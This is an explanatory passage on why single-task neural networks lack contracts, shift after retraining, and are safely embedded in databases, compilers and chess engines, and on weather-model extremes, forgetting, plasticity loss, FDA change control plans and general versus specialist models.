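Ordinary code can check the size of an image, but it can't check whether the image shows a digit or whether the mail resembles the test images. The network's probabilities add up to one for every input, apart from rounding, but its accuracy is only an average. A program that calls a correct sorting function five times gets five correct lists, but a program that needs the network to read five digits is more likely to get an error than one that needs a single digit. If the network reads 98.5 per cent of digits correctly and the errors are independent, the chance of reading a five-digit postcode correctly is 0.985⁵, or about 92.7 per cent, so the program gets about one postcode in 14 wrong.

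Training data contains only examples, so it can't stand in for the missing specification. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) describes a case from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when researchers wanted networks that could detect the disease in chest scans. For comparison with the infected patients, they used a common dataset of scans that all came from children, and the resulting networks told adults from children. The training worked as designed, since age separated the two groups in the data, but the researchers hadn't specified anywhere that age shouldn't matter.

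Training a network differs from compiling a program because a dataset has no definition that settles how the result must behave. A programming language's definition determines what source code means, so two correct compilers may produce different binaries, but both binaries must behave as the definition requires. When D'Amour and colleagues trained networks on identical data, the networks handled altered images differently. None had been trained incorrectly, because the data didn't determine what a network should do with such images.

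*Machine Learning with Requirements* argues that developers should write requirements separately and verify that a network meets them, but they can only do this to a limited extent. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) point out in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that programmers need machine learning precisely when they can't express the desired behaviour as ordinary logic. If the postal service could fully specify what a seven looks like, it could write that as a program and wouldn't need the network. Partial requirements are still useful, and the engineers of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks wrote several and proved some of them. Writing and proving requirements is still far from routine, however, and *From Failure to Alignment A Requirements Engineering Framework for Machine Learning* (2026) argues that developers lack a systematic process for working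 out what a machine learning system should be required to do.

### Changing one thing changes the rest

Contracts also let a programmer change one component without rereading all the others. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine learning undermines this, a problem they summarize as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the typical values of one of a network's 20 inputs change, the network may rely more or less on the other 19 after retraining. Adding an input, removing one or adjusting a training setting can have the same effect.

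In one of their examples, a shop changes its product numbers. To ease the switch, engineers feed both the old and the new numbers to a network, and the network keeps relying on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. The program may still run without an error message, but its predictions for those products get worse.

Fixing a fault in a network's input can make the network less accurate. If the postal service's scanner made every image slightly too dark, the digit reader would have learned from dark images. If a technician then fixed the scanner, the reader would receive lighter images than those in its training data, and its error rate might go up. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of any input that another team might change, at least until someone has tested the new version. But the frozen copies go out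 of date, and someone has to maintain them.

Other programs can also come to depend on a network's errors. Suppose the customs office trains a small network to correct the digit reader's ten probabilities for customs forms. If the postal service then improves the digit reader, the customs network will keep correcting errors that no longer happen. Sculley and colleagues warn that in a long chain of such corrections, improving any one network can make the whole system worse. They also warn that other teams may use a network's outputs without telling the people who maintain it.

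Improving one network can make a majority vote among several networks less accurate. Suppose three networks vote on which digit appears in each of 1,000 images. Network A misreads 60 images, and B and C misread 40 each, but no two networks misread the same image, so the majority is always right. Engineers then retrain A and cut its errors to 30, but B also misreads all 30 of those images. The vote now fails on those 30 images.

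### New errors after retraining

A retrained network can be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled. Suppose the old digit reader misread 150 of the 10,000 test images and a new one misreads 120. The new one might have fixed 90 of the old errors and introduced 60 new ones, which researchers call negative flips. The test error falls from 1.5 to 1.2 per cent, but someone whose letters have always arrived may stop getting them.

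Ordinary software, like a network, can get worse after an update, so programmers keep a list of old cases and run them all before releasing a new version. The same method works for a network, as long as engineers compare the two versions image by image. Fixing the failures is harder. In ordinary code, a programmer can often find the line responsible and work out what else depends on it, but a network has no such line. Engineers can add a penalty during training that keeps the new network's outputs close to the old one's on images the old one read correctly, though this usually means giving up some of the improvement.

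It is safer to arrange the program so that a wrong output can't do much harm. Database engineers, compiler engineers and chess programmers have each found ways to do this.

### Searching near a prediction

A database often stores its records in order of a key, such as a customer number or a timestamp, and needs to find a record quickly from its key. A program can do this with binary search, which looks at the middle record, discards the half that can't contain the key, and repeats. Searching a million records this way takes at most 20 comparisons, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. Databases usually speed up the search with a B-tree, which stores selected keys and uses them to narrow the search to smaller and smaller groups of records.

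Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, proposed predicting the position instead. If F(key) is the share of stored keys that are no larger than the given key, and N is the number of records, the record's position is

p = F(key) × N

A trained model can learn to approximate F. If a million keys run from 1,000,000 to 1,999,999 without gaps, one subtraction gives the exact position of any key, while a B-tree would still have to search its nodes. Real keys are less regular, so the model's prediction will usually be slightly off.

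Programmers can run the model on every stored key and record its largest error in each direction. If the true position is never more than 12 places below the prediction or 20 places above it, the record must be at one of 12 + 1 + 20 = 33 positions. Binary search needs at most six comparisons to find it, because 33 is between 2⁵ and 2⁶. This worst-case guarantee holds for every stored key and doesn't require formal verification, because there are few enough keys to test them all.

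New keys can make the search range wrong. If a programmer adds 25 records with keys lower than all the others, every old record moves up 25 places, but the model's predictions stay the same. A record that was 10 places above its predicted position is now 35 places above it, so the program would search the 33 positions in the old range and wrongly conclude that the record didn't exist. The programmer has to run the model on all the keys again to get a new range, and retrain the model if that range is too wide. Kraska and colleagues note that a B-tree's guarantee also covers only its stored keys, and that programs have to rebalance B-trees as data arrives.

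Keys that aren't in the database cause another problem. A program may ask for the first record after noon on 3 May, even if no record has that timestamp. The recorded range doesn't cover this key, and the model might predict a position far from the right one. Kraska and colleagues suggest using a model whose predictions never decrease as the key increases, or widening the search whenever it ends at the edge of the range.

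The program can also search without the range. It can start at the predicted position and look 1, 2, 4, 8 and more places away until it has gone past the key, then use binary search on the last stretch. Because the records are in order, this always gives the right answer, and the model's errors affect only the speed. If a prediction were off by 500,000 places, the search would need about 40 comparisons, roughly twice as many as a binary search without any prediction.

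Speed was also the main difficulty in practice. Kraska and colleagues first trained a single network with two layers of 32 neurons on 200 million timestamps from a university's web server. It took about 80,000 nanoseconds per prediction, compared with about 300 for a lookup in a B-tree. Much of that time was overhead from software designed for larger networks, but the small network's predictions for individual records were also imprecise. They therefore used a top-level model to choose among thousands of simpler models, each covering part of the data.

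This design worked much better. On a database of about 200 million places sorted by longitude, one version took 98 nanoseconds per lookup and used 0.15 megabytes of memory, against 265 nanoseconds and 13 megabytes for the fastest B-tree. On the web server's timestamps, which were harder to learn, the same design took 222 nanoseconds against 260. With text keys, the best learned version was only slightly faster than the best B-tree, and most other learned versions were slower. The lower-stage models worked best as straight-line formulas, so most of the successful index wasn't a neural network in the usual sense.

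Programmers can also build a hybrid index, in which the program measures each lower model's worst error and replaces the model with a B-tree if that error is above a set limit. If the data were extremely hard to learn, nearly the whole index would become a B-tree.

*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a review of algorithms that use predictions, describes how later indexes have improved on this. The PGM-index lets the programmer choose the largest acceptable error ε and covers the keys with as few straight lines as possible. It never needs more than n/(2ε) lines for n keys, so a million keys with an error of at most 16 places need no more than 31,250. It can also add new keys, with proven limits on the work required. Another index, ALEX, leaves gaps between records to make room for new ones, but the evidence that it performs well comes from experiments rather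 than a proof. Benchmarks show that the speed of such indexes still varies with the data and with the order in which new records arrive.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that a recorded error range applies only to the model and data that were measured. If a model could be wrong by any amount, the program must be able to search a wider range or the whole index.

The same idea works for a Bloom filter, a compact structure that tests whether a key is in a set. It never misses a key that is in the set, but it sometimes gives a false positive by accepting one that isn't. A trained classifier can do the job in less space, but it may reject keys that are in the set. Programmers therefore run it on all the stored keys and put the rejected ones into a small ordinary Bloom filter as a backup. The combination never misses a stored key. Its false positive rate depends on which keys people look up, so programmers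 can still specify that rate only as an average.

### Choosing among safe changes to a program

Compilers turn source code into machine code, and good ones also make it smaller or faster. One method is inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's contents. If the function square multiplies a number by itself, the compiler can replace the call square(5) with 5 × 5, and then with 25. If nothing else calls the function, the compiler can delete it. But copying a long function into 50 places could make the program much larger.

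Compilers decide when to inline function calls using rules of thumb that engineers have adjusted over many years. In *MLGO*, Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021) replaced these rules with a small network in LLVM, a widely used compiler system. For each function call, the network receives 11 numbers, such as the size of the function and how many of its inputs are constants, and outputs "inline" or "don't inline".

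Both answers leave the program's meaning unchanged. Ordinary code still carries out the inlining, and it handles calls without the network when correctness or the programmer's instructions determine the answer. The researchers' rule was to replace only the code that makes the decision and keep the code that preserves the program's meaning. This guarantee depends on the ordinary code being correct. Unusual choices by the network might trigger an old compiler bug that the previous rules happened to avoid.

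Nobody knows the best decision for every call, so the researchers had no correct answers to train the network on. They first trained it to imitate the existing rules, then improved it with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on how much smaller the finished program became. They took the training data from more than 28,000 modules of one of Google's search applications.

The best version made that application's machine code 5.94 per cent smaller than the standard compiler did at its strongest size-reducing setting. A simpler network, trained in about 12 hours with a different method, achieved a 4.95 per cent reduction. The networks also shrank programs they hadn't seen in training, and they continued to work after months of changes to the original programs. This matters because programmers don't want to retrain part of their compiler every time they edit their code.

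The finished network is frozen, so the compiler still gives the same output for the same input. The measured overhead fits Karpathy's claim that a network's running time is constant. Memory use rose by 0.65 per cent, and compiling a large module took about 1 per cent longer. Most of the extra time went on ordinary code that calculated the network's 11 inputs, and the network itself added very little.

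A bad decision can still make the program larger or slow the compiler down. In theory, if the network output "inline" too often, the program would remain correct but could become too large for later compiler stages to process easily. The researchers therefore set a firm limit on how much a module could grow.

Trofin and colleagues also planned for cases where the network makes one customer's program larger just before a release. An engineer could go back to an earlier version of the network, use the old rules for the affected module, or train a special network on that module alone, which might take a day on a powerful workstation. They wrote that they had little experience with such emergencies.

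For less urgent problems, they would first add the failing case to the training data and retrain. If that didn't work, they would look for useful information missing from the network's inputs. They expected that adding inputs and retraining would not normally worsen results on the earlier training programs. Sculley and colleagues would expect more trouble, because adding an input can change how a network uses all the others. Compiler engineers can recompile the old programs and compare the sizes to check whether results got worse.

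### Scoring chess positions

In the chess program Stockfish, the network has a larger role. Ordinary code lists the legal moves, searches through possible replies and detects checkmate. When the code stops searching a line of play, a small network scores the position reached. The code then works backwards through the scores, assuming that each side picks its best move, and chooses what to play. The network never proposes a move, so an error in its weights cannot make Stockfish play an illegal one.

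The network has to be fast because Stockfish scores a huge number of positions before each move. The network's first layer adds up weights for the pieces on their squares. Most moves change only a few squares, so the program can usually subtract the weights for a piece's old square and add those for its new one instead of recalculating the whole sum. The network also uses whole numbers, which avoids the rounding problems that affected language models and verifiers.

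Searching ahead corrects some of the network's mistakes. Suppose White captures a knight and the network scores the position as three pawns better for White, even though Black can now take White's queen. If the code searches one move further, the network scores the position after the queen is taken, perhaps as six pawns worse for White. The code uses this score instead and decides against capturing the knight. But search can't fix a mistake that the network repeats in nearly every position the search reaches, as KataGo's losses to the ring attack showed.

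Nobody can prove that a new network will make Stockfish play better, so the developers test it statistically. Volunteers lend their computers to play games between the current version and the changed one. The test compares two possibilities, such as that the change adds nothing and that it adds 2 points on the Elo rating scale. A 2-point advantage means an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−2/400)) ≈ 0.5029

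or 50.29 per cent. If there were no draws, the test would keep a running total and add ln(0.5029/0.5) ≈ 0.0057 for every win by the new version. For every loss, it would add ln(0.4971/0.5) ≈ −0.0058. The change passes if the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 and fails if it reaches −2.94. Until then, the games continue.

This is a sequential probability ratio test. With these limits, a worthless change has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, and a change worth 2 points has about a 5 per cent chance of failing. Very good and very bad changes reach a limit quickly, which saves computing time. A change worth 2 points would need about 160,000 games on average in this simplified version. Draws make the results less variable, so real tests need fewer games.

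Even so, the test measures only average results, so a new network could pass while playing worse in some openings. The Stockfish developers can accept this because they want the program to win more games overall. In mail sorting, a better average would probably be less acceptable to customers whose letters had stopped arriving.

### When code can't check the answer

These programs use a network for decisions where they can tolerate mistakes. A bad prediction makes a database slower, a bad inlining decision makes a program larger, and a bad score makes Stockfish play worse. Ordinary code guarantees, without relying on the weights, that the database still returns the right record, the compiled program still means the same thing, and the chess move is still legal.

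The digit reader can't work this way, because its answer is what the postal service needs. No simple program can check whether a seven is really a seven, but the postal service can use other information to catch some errors. Suppose 40,000 of the 100,000 possible five-digit postcodes are in use, and a misread code is equally likely to be any of the 100,000. Checking against a list of valid postcodes would then catch about 60 per cent of the misread codes, and the share of letters with an undetected error would fall from 7.3 to about 2.9 per cent. Comparing the postcode with the name of the town would catch more. A hospital that uses a network to look for pneumonia usually has no such list to check the answer against.

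Some programs have to act before anyone can tell whether a prediction was right. Zhao and colleagues describe how researchers prove limits on the damage a wrong prediction can do. Researchers mainly use two measures to compare the algorithm's result with the best possible result. Consistency is the comparison when the prediction is perfect, and robustness is the comparison when it may be wrong by any amount.

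The main example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, without knowing how many days the season will last. A skier who ignores predictions can rent for 99 days and buy on day 100, which never costs more than about twice the lowest possible amount. If a network predicts the length of the season, one rule is to buy on day 50 when the prediction is at least 100 days, and otherwise to wait until day 200.

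If the network correctly predicts a long season, the skier pays 49 in rent and 100 for the skis, for a total of 149, whereas buying on the first day would have cost 100. If the network predicts a long season but it lasts only 50 days, the skier still pays 149, whereas renting throughout would have cost 50. If the network predicts a short season but it lasts at least 200 days, the skier pays 199 in rent and 100 for the skis, for a total of 299 instead of 100. The rule therefore costs at most about 1.5 times the minimum when the network is right and 3 times when it is wrong.

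A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how much the rule relies on the network, with smaller values meaning more reliance. The limits are 1 + λ when the prediction is right and 1 + 1/λ when it may be wrong, so at λ = 0.1 they are 1.1 and 11. Using the prediction saves the skier money when it is right but risks a greater loss than ignoring it. Zhao and colleagues note that when the purchase price is large, no deterministic rule can do better on both measures.

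A guarantee like this still holds after engineers retrain the network, because it covers every possible prediction. When a guarantee depends on measurements of one particular network, such as a learned index's error range, engineers have to repeat those measurements after retraining.

A program can lack a guarantee that each of its components has, because one component's output may change the problem that the next one has to solve. For example, if a database wrongly predicts how many records a search will return and therefore picks a slow method, the user may wait too long even if a scheduler arranges the resulting work almost perfectly. Zhao and colleagues give conditions under which guarantees combine, but programmers have to show that their own system meets them. The usual proofs also leave out the time and computation needed to run and retrain the network.

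A fallback to ordinary code works only if the program notices a mistake while it can still undo the action. A database can search again, but the postal service can't easily recall a letter that has already left for the wrong city.

Language models are harder to fit into this theory because their outputs are often free text, which has no standard measure of error. Zhao and colleagues write that programmers would first have to convert the text into a defined kind of prediction, then prove a new guarantee for it. Many products have a person check the output. Karpathy's example is Cursor, a program for writing code with language models, which shows proposed changes in red and green for a programmer to accept or reject. This makes checking faster, but a programmer who is tired or in a hurry may still accept a change that doesn't work.

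## What a single-task network gives up in adaptability and generality

Suppose a country adds letters to its postcodes. The digit reader has only ten outputs, so it classifies every letter as a digit. Its engineers can add 26 outputs, which takes 26 × 101 = 2,626 new weights and constants, but they also need thousands of labelled images of letters, another round of training and another test. A company that reads postcodes with a general-purpose model can change a line of its prompt and let its interface accept 36 characters instead of ten.

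The digit reader has limited adaptability and generality. Adaptability is how easily people can adjust a system when its task or surroundings change. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do without further training. A system can have one without the other. The digit reader does a single task, but retraining it to read barred sevens takes only a few minutes of computing once someone has the images. A general-purpose model can do thousands of tasks, but retraining it from scratch can cost millions of dollars.

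Adapting the model takes more work than changing one line of the prompt. To find out how often the model misreads handwritten letters, the company has to test it on labelled images, though it needs far fewer than the engineers need for training.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes skill at a task from efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argues that only the second counts as intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If one network needs 60,000 labelled images to read letters with 98.5 per cent accuracy and another needs 200, they are equally skilled, but the second is much more adaptable.

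Drexler similarly distinguishes learning from competence, which usually go together in people. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and could probably have used the same ability to learn other things. Chollet points out that this reasoning fails for a chess program, because its programmers may have done the learning.

In his terms, the digit reader is robust, meaning it handles new examples of a familiar kind. A flexible system can handle a broad category of tasks without human help, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. His example is a household robot that makes a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. He reserves "generality" for systems that can take on entirely new tasks across the whole range of human activity, a stricter standard than counting the tasks a system can already do.

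Chollet also asks how much of a system's adaptation comes from its developers. If an engineer retrains the digit reader to read barred sevens, the engineer has found the problem and worked out the fix, so the improvement is little evidence of the network's own flexibility.

He accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want a system to do the task as first specified. A postal service whose postcodes and customers' handwriting never changed would lose nothing by using a network that couldn't adapt.

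Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure skill acquisition, making them easy for people and hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tying intelligence to one class of puzzles may measure only aptitude for those puzzles. The objection is fair for ranking AI systems in general, but a postal service can avoid the problem by counting how many labelled letters each network needs.

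### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Engineers can't collect examples of an event that hasn't happened yet. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* using FourCastNet, a single-task network that forecasts the weather. It takes the state of the global atmosphere, described by 20 variables, and predicts the state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to several days.

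The researchers trained one version of the network on all the weather data from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed every sample in which the air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all the tropical cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. For two more versions, they removed the strong storms from only one region, the western Pacific in one version and the North Atlantic in the other. They trained each version from five random starting points, which made 25 networks. Each network took about a week to train on four high-end graphics chips.

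Researchers tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, roughly Category 5. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 85 miles an hour in a single day. Each version of the model had five networks, each run from 51 slightly different starting conditions, for a total of 255 forecasts of Lee. Nearly all the forecasts from the full and control versions fell below 970 hectopascals, although about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, and the pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days.

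The other storms followed the same pattern. Even when the researchers started a forecast after a storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, the network predicted that the storm would weaken, back towards the pressures in its training data. The control version did well, so the smaller amount of data can't explain the failure.

The network trained without strong storms predicted moderate storms when people needed to prepare for devastating Category 5 ones. A forecaster would have had no warning of this error, since nothing in the network's output indicated that these forecasts were wrong. It was about as good as the full version at predicting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the strongest ones.

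The versions whose training data excluded strong storms from only one region did better. They predicted that Category 5 storms in that region would intensify, often to pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For three of 13 Pacific storms, the version trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as the one trained on the full data, presumably because it had learned from strong storms in other oceans.

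All the training sets contained plenty of low-pressure storms from outside the tropics, but these didn't help the network predict strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat of condensing water, while storms further from the equator get theirs from contrasts between warm and cold air. The network could apply what it had learned to a new place if the storms there worked in the same way, but it couldn't infer how strong cyclones behave from weak ones.

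Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because training it takes little compute. They predicted, but did not show, that other weather networks have the same limit. Later researchers have tested newer networks on record-breaking weather, with conflicting results.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several networks with HRES, a leading forecasting program that solves equations for the motion of the atmosphere. The comparison used temperatures and wind speeds from 2018 and 2020 that broke the local record for that calendar month, in data going back to 1979. Most of the networks were more accurate than HRES on ordinary days, but HRES was more accurate on records at nearly all forecast lengths. The networks' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record.

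Part of the difference may come from what the networks were trained to output. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees, and the record is 40. A network trained to minimise squared error does best with the forecast f that minimises

½(36 − f)² + ½(42 − f)²

which is f = 39. The network therefore never forecasts a record, although there is a 50 per cent chance of one. HRES calculates one possible future, so it might give 42. Probabilistic networks avoid the problem by producing many possible futures, and about half of them should break the record.

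Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) that this made the earlier comparison unfair. They tested two probabilistic networks against a physics-based program that also produces many forecasts, using land temperatures from 2022. They scored the forecast probability p of a record with (p − o)², where o is 1 if the record occurred and 0 otherwise. Three days ahead, the networks' scores on records were 21 and 24 per cent better than the physics-based program's. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than all of the physics-based forecasts, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the networks. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9 and 16 per cent, but the networks still had better scores overall.

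*Beyond the record* (2026) reports that probabilistic networks beat leading physics-based systems on most variables when conditions exceed local records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) shows that even for networks that give a single forecast, the ranking depends strongly on the measure. Testing only on days when a record occurred favours a program that predicts records often, because it leaves out false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tried to allow for this by also looking at days when a program forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

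Tropical cyclones remain harder to forecast. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, one of the networks in the heat study, on storms from 2025. FGN predicted the location better than the physics-based program for about 90 per cent of 41 storms, but it tended to underestimate their strongest winds for the first several days of a forecast.

None of these newer studies removed strong events from the training data, so they don't contradict the cyclone experiment. London's 40-degree heat in July 2022 was unprecedented there but not in Seville, so a network trained on global data may have learned from similar heat elsewhere. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines this possibility for Dubai's extreme rainfall in 2024, which Zhang and colleagues say the network GraphCast predicted well. It is still unknown whether the newest networks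 could predict a storm stronger than every storm in their training data, including those from other regions.

### How new training erases old skills

Training a network on new examples can make it worse at what it already does. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a network with two weights is enough to show how it happens.

Suppose the network gives each image a score for being a seven. It looks at two features: x₁ is 1 if the image has a horizontal stroke at the top, and x₂ is 1 if it has a slanting stem. The score is

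f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at zero. In task A, the network learns to give sevens a score of 1. A seven has both features, so gradient descent raises both weights equally until w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and the score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

In task B, the network trains only on fives and learns to give them a score of 0. A five has the top stroke but no slanting stem, so its score starts at 0.5. For the loss ½(f − y)², where y is the correct score, the gradient for each weight is (f − y)xᵢ. The gradient for w₂ is zero because x₂ = 0, so only w₁ changes, and it falls to 0. The network now scores fives correctly, but a seven scores 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

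The weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1 would have been right for both digits. Training on fives alone didn't reach them because the loss no longer included any sevens, so damage to task A didn't raise the loss. If the engineer mixes sevens and fives, gradient descent reaches those weights. A digit reader has 79,510 adjustable numbers rather than two, but most of them affect every digit, so training on one digit alone can still damage performance on the others.

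The postal service can easily mix in the old data because it can keep its 60,000 images. This is harder for a company that adapts someone else's general-purpose model and doesn't have the original training data. Such a model also has more abilities to lose, and training it for one task may damage some that nobody thinks to test.

The training method affects how much a model forgets. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a language model to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers among those the model produces itself. In models from the Llama and Qwen families, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting and did at least as well on the new task. They attribute this mainly to training on the model's own answers.

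*RL's Razor* (2025) reports a similar advantage for reinforcement learning and finds that forgetting can be predicted from how far training shifts a model's output probabilities. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(k) ln(p(k)/q(k)), where p and q are the probabilities before and after training, and it is zero if they are identical. A model's own answers already have a fairly high probability, so rewarding the good ones usually requires a smaller shift than training it on answers from another source. With supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, even small gains on the new task came with a sharp loss of earlier abilities.

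### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also become worse at learning anything new, whether or not it remembers its old tasks. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. A thousand kinds of object make 499,500 pairs, so they could add new tasks almost indefinitely without making them harder.

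The networks got up to 88 per cent of test images right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, which can only take weighted sums of its inputs, and some did worse. The researchers trained the networks on each task before testing them on it, so forgetting can't explain the decline.

Inactive neurons seem to be part of the cause. If training makes a ReLU neuron's weighted total negative for every input, the neuron always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then have no effect on the loss, so their gradient is zero and gradient descent stops changing them. The researchers found that many neurons became inactive as training went on, while others came to duplicate each other.

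In one experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, then 15, up to 100. At first, continuing from the old weights gave better results than starting again. After 40 kinds it gave worse results, and by the end the network was 5 per cent less accurate than one trained from scratch. This supports developers' usual practice of freezing a network for use and later training a new one on the old and new data together.

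A network's performance can deteriorate even when its task doesn't change. When Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on a surface with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every time.

Several changes to training helped networks keep their ability to learn. One was a penalty on large weights, like the weight decay that removed the memorised answers from the addition network. The best was continual backpropagation, which regularly gives new random weights to a tiny share of the least-used neurons. Networks trained with it kept this ability throughout the tests. Some popular techniques, including the Adam training algorithm, made the loss of this ability worse.

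Later work has tried to prevent the problem by changing the network's design. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) starts from evidence that purely linear networks don't lose plasticity, but these networks can only learn simple relationships, so it proposes neurons that balance linear and nonlinear behaviour. Other researchers, cited in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), have worked on new activation functions (the digit reader uses a ReLU).

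Size alone may not protect general-purpose models from this problem. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

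Models with 5 million and 12 million parameters became slower at learning Vietnamese immediately after the first cycle. A model with 83 million parameters began to decline only after the seventh, when it had processed 280 billion tokens. Every model eventually declined, including the largest, which had 314 million parameters. Larger models began to decline later, but less than proportionally, so a model ten times larger took less than ten times as long to start declining. The changes were small, though, and today's leading models are far larger than any of these.

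Before the decline, training on other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese slightly faster, and the 314-million-parameter model gained more from it than the 53-million-parameter one.

Both problems also occur in other networks. A general-purpose model with frozen weights can often handle a new task through its prompt, so developers need to retrain it less often. A single-task network normally has to be retrained, but this takes little compute when the network is small.

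### Updating a medical network

Retraining can be the cheapest part of updating a network. Suppose a hospital uses a network to look for pneumonia in X-rays and then buys a new scanner. If the maker leaves the network unchanged, the tested error rate may no longer apply. The maker can retrain it, but regulators may then want new evidence that the retrained network is safe.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that uses AI. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*, makers must file a new submission each time they significantly change an authorised device, unless the change is covered by an authorised predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Without such a plan, makers might leave a network unchanged even when they know how to improve it.

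The FDA's answer is to let makers get approval for changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should contain:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them
- an assessment of their effects

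The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes the plan covers without a new submission for each one. For the pneumonia network, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the new version missed no more cases than the old one on a fixed set of X-rays.

A plan like this lets a maker update the network while keeping some of the predictability of a frozen one, because the maker has already decided what may change and which tests the new version must pass. Ropes & Gray (2024) suggest that such a plan may be especially useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

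The guidance covers only changes that someone can describe beforehand. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that it also explains which changes still need a new submission. A maker can plan for new scanners, but would have struggled in 2019 to plan for a lung disease that nobody had yet seen. A single task makes planning easier because the maker knows what the network is for and which errors matter.

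### Specialists and general models on the same task

In some fields, general-purpose models have outperformed systems that people had adapted for the task. This makes their generality a greater advantage than it would be if specialised systems always did each job better.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) directly compares a general-purpose model with a version specialized for one contest. The general-purpose model, o1, was trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's researchers gave it extra training on programming problems to produce o1-ioi, a version for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. They also designed a procedure that generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and chose up to 50 to submit.

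The specialisation improved o1's results in programming contests. Its rating on Codeforces, a contest site, rose from 1673 to 1807 with the extra training and to 2214 with the full selection procedure, which put it above 98 per cent of human competitors. In the 2024 Olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, and a gold medal required about 360. It would have scored 156 on average if the 50 submissions had been chosen at random.

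OpenAI's next model, o3, used no hand-designed procedure for programming contests, but it reached a Codeforces rating of 2724. That is 510 points above o1-ioi, which by the Elo formula means finishing ahead of it about 95 per cent of the time. On the same Olympiad problems, o3 scored 395.64 with 50 submissions, enough for gold. It often checked an answer by writing a second program that was slow but simple and comparing the two outputs. The researchers had designed checks like this by hand for o1-ioi, whereas o3 developed them during reinforcement learning.

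The o1-ioi model was itself an adapted general-purpose model, so comparing it with o3 doesn't test a single-task network against a general one. It was also based on an older model, and o3 had much more training, so the result doesn't show that specialising is a mistake. It does suggest that improving the general model can soon bring larger gains than carefully adapting the old one.

Hand-designed procedures can still help weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar process of generating, grouping and ranking programs to bring gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model that anyone can download, to gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad.

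More general models have also outscored specialised systems on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 points out of 42 on that year's problems, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into a formal language that a computer could check, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35, enough for gold, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits. The comparison is imperfect because Google had given Gemini extra preparation in mathematics and the problems differed between the two years.

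A computer can check every step of the specialised systems' formal proofs, an advantage that the scores don't reflect. People had to read and mark the proofs that the general models wrote in ordinary language.

### Where specialists still lead

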